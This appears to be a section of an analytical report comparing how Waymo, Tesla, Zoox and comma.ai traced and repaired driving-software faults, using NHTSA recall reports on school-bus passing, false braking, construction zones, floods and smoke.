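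Later violations are stronger evidence against the update. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded at least 24 violations, at least four of them since the update (Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*). On 19 January, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop arm out while children waited to cross. Koopman counts the December recall as a second failed repair, but the recall report describes only the November software, so the January violations are evidence against only one fix.

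One of these incidents was caused by a remote worker's wrong answer, which no change to the driving policy would have corrected. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes the incident, in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car travelling towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

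The police would count this as another violation after the update, although the car had stopped correctly until a person gave it false information. It is less certain why the car needed to send the question, since the weather was clear and the bus's red lights were flashing. The system may have been uncertain about the lights, or Waymo may have added the question as a precaution.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency hasn't concluded that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential in its public file (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School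 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

Most incidents came after the update, but they may still have become less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened roughly 36 school weeks after that. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout, the weekly number could have fallen by almost three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the update. If the fleet was driving more, the drop per mile could have been larger.

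But if the violations ended in March, as Waymo's statement might suggest, the later ones happened within about 14 school weeks. For them to be the majority, the weekly number can't have fallen by much more than a third. In that case the November update did little, and whatever Waymo changed afterwards did more. However, a lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations stopped, because many of the known cases were caught by bus cameras, which not every district has.

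Koopman also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 tickets to vehicles that passed school buses, and about 98% of drivers who received one in the first half of the school year didn't receive a second. He concludes that people are "more trainable" than a robotaxi. The figure is weak evidence for that, because he also estimates that only about 1% of the city's drivers were caught at all, so even drivers who had learned nothing from their first ticket would be unlikely to get another within a few months.

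### Tesla's withdrawn update

Tesla corrected a different kind of fault much faster in October 2021. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives an almost hour-by-hour account. Late on Saturday 23 October, the company released a new version of its software to customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

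Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, returned the car to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, its engineers had reliably reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a correction. They tested the correction overnight and began releasing it on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault and knew of no crashes. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the withdrawn version as FSD 10.3 and its replacement as 10.3.1.

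Tesla attributes the fault to a lost connection between two of the car's computer chips, which could happen when a parked car woke from a standby mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should, so the system sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles. These errors could trigger the warnings and the brakes.

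We can therefore learn little from this case about how to correct a learned policy. The neural networks produced the wrong speeds because of the lost connection, not because of anything they had learned. The engineers could restore the connection without retraining the networks or knowing what their weights represent. They also had a sequence of events that produced the fault every time, so they could check that the new version no longer failed. Waymo's fault depended on predictions about other road users, which are much harder to reproduce exactly.

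Tesla's software has also had faults in the driving itself. In February 2023, the company recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta because the system could misbehave around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune (2023)). The recall covered general driving behaviour rather than one reproducible error.

### One fault with several causes

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, quickly corrected a fault that it could trace to a single prediction. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the kind of situation involved, in which a car creeps out of a driveway and stops, but the robotaxi's system predicts too confidently that the car will continue into the road. The robotaxi plans its path around that prediction and can't react in time.

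Zoox stopped all its driverless cars, then let them drive again on slower roads two days later, after simulations had shown that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour. It confirmed the cause on the third day and had updated all 270 vehicles by the ninth. It filed the recall report with NHTSA two weeks after finishing the update, and filed another for a different fault three weeks later. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes this second fault, in which a stationary or very slow robotaxi could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving. The reports don't link the two faults, so there is no reason to treat the second as a side effect of the first repair.

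A later Zoox fault took much longer to correct because it had several causes. In August 2025, a robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of the oncoming lane. By early December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which a vehicle unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near a junction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists three causes: the system mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route changed unexpectedly, or the car made a clumsy attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November corrected only some of these cases, and a second followed on 19 December. The first update may have fully removed one of the causes, but checking only whether lane crossings still occurred would not have shown this.

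Waymo had a similar problem with motorway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

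The earlier measures had not solved the whole problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The remedy addresses both errors by changing how the car weighs hazards and improving its perception. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. All affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo filed the report three days later, too soon to show whether the new remedy had worked.

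### Keeping cars away from the problem

A company can also leave the driving policy unchanged and stop sending its cars into situations they handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding.

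Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this restriction an interim remedy and says the final one was still in development in May. NHTSA told the company to amend the report because it didn't describe the final remedy. The restriction can't damage the policy's other skills, since it doesn't change the policy. But it protects a car only if Waymo predicts the flood, so a car that meets unexpected water may still drive into it.

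Austin's schools asked Waymo for this kind of restriction around school buses. They wanted it to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined. Koopman suggests less drastic versions, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the relevant times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The second would also prevent violations when the system misreads the bus's lights, but vehicles would sometimes wait unnecessarily.

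On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and no cones blocked the road. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released a software update to all 105 vehicles to improve how they detect and respond to smoke.

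Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause field blank. The company may still have found the cause, since the report describes a root-cause investigation and discussions with NHTSA about it. Waymo left the same field blank in its school bus report and explained the cause elsewhere. Zoox found no other event of this kind, so even several months without another one would be weak evidence that the update works. Other driverless cars had also obstructed emergency services. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had described a "clear pattern" of such interference (Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026)).

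### Crashes without a public explanation

For some of the most serious cases, the public record doesn't show which software was running. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, each of which killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 that was standing still in a live motorway lane. In Florida, a lorry clipped the car and pushed it into a second lorry. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car from behind.

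The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had sent to NHTSA. These confirm that a driver-assistance system was on and that the car was at a standstill. Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and the field showing whether the car was within the system's intended operating area, calling them confidential business information. The car may have stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, because the driver didn't respond to warnings, or for some other reason. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update introduced the behaviour or a later one removed it.

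comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars, using the open-source system openpilot. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating five crashes that were linked to the device and killed three people in total. Barrientos reports in *Federal Probe Opens Into Aftermarket Self-Driving Hardware After Three Deaths* that investigators are looking at modified versions of the software as a possible factor. Openpilot's code is public, but anyone can change it, so investigators first have to establish which version each car was running.

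### Do readable systems get fixed faster?

The recall reports don't allow a fair comparison between readable and opaque systems, but they give the time each repair took. The times in the table run from the first event or report the company mentions until all affected cars in service had the new software. For Tesla, they run until the rollout began, because customers installed the update themselves.

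| Fault | Cause according to the company | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: false warnings and braking | Lost connection between two chips | 1 day |
| Zoox: car creeping out of a driveway | Overconfident prediction | 9 days |
| Zoox: smoke | Not given | 25 days |
| Waymo: school buses | New predictions triggered a feature for giving way | 56 days |
| Waymo: construction zones | Wrong priorities, missed zones or both | 79 days |
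| Zoox: crossing lane lines | Several, including wrong labels and route changes | 115 days |

The two fastest repairs each fixed a fault that engineers had traced to one specific cause. Both explanations involve a quantity people can read, either another vehicle's speed or its predicted path. This fits the idea that readable intermediate outputs help engineers find faults. But a company can only name such a quantity if its system has one. None of the six reports describes a system known to turn camera images into a path with nothing readable in between, so the table has no opaque system to compare with.

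Recall counts can't fill this gap. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and Zoox's smoke recall covered 105, so a rare fault is far more likely to appear in Waymo's fleet. Robotaxi companies also own their cars and can review every drive, whereas Tesla learned of its false braking from customers.

Koopman speculates that opacity may have caused Waymo's trouble with school buses. He had predicted that end-to-end learning would improve ordinary driving but make rare situations hard to correct, and he suspects that Waymo had recently made a major shift toward it. Waymo's account gives his explanation limited support at most. The fault followed an update and outlasted the first repair, as he would expect, but engineers identified a specific change as the cause within weeks. If the later violations had other causes, such as the remote worker's wrong answer, they could have continued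 even if the system had been easy to understand.

The reports are even less informative about the repairs' side effects. None gives the number of test scenarios that passed before the update and failed after it. Waymo's school bus and construction-zone updates also contained other improvements, so a later change in the cars' behaviour might not come from the repair. To measure what a repair did, investigators would need the software version involved in each incident and the number of comparable situations the cars met before and after the update. For school buses, that means counting the stopped buses that Waymo's cars waited for as well as those they passed.
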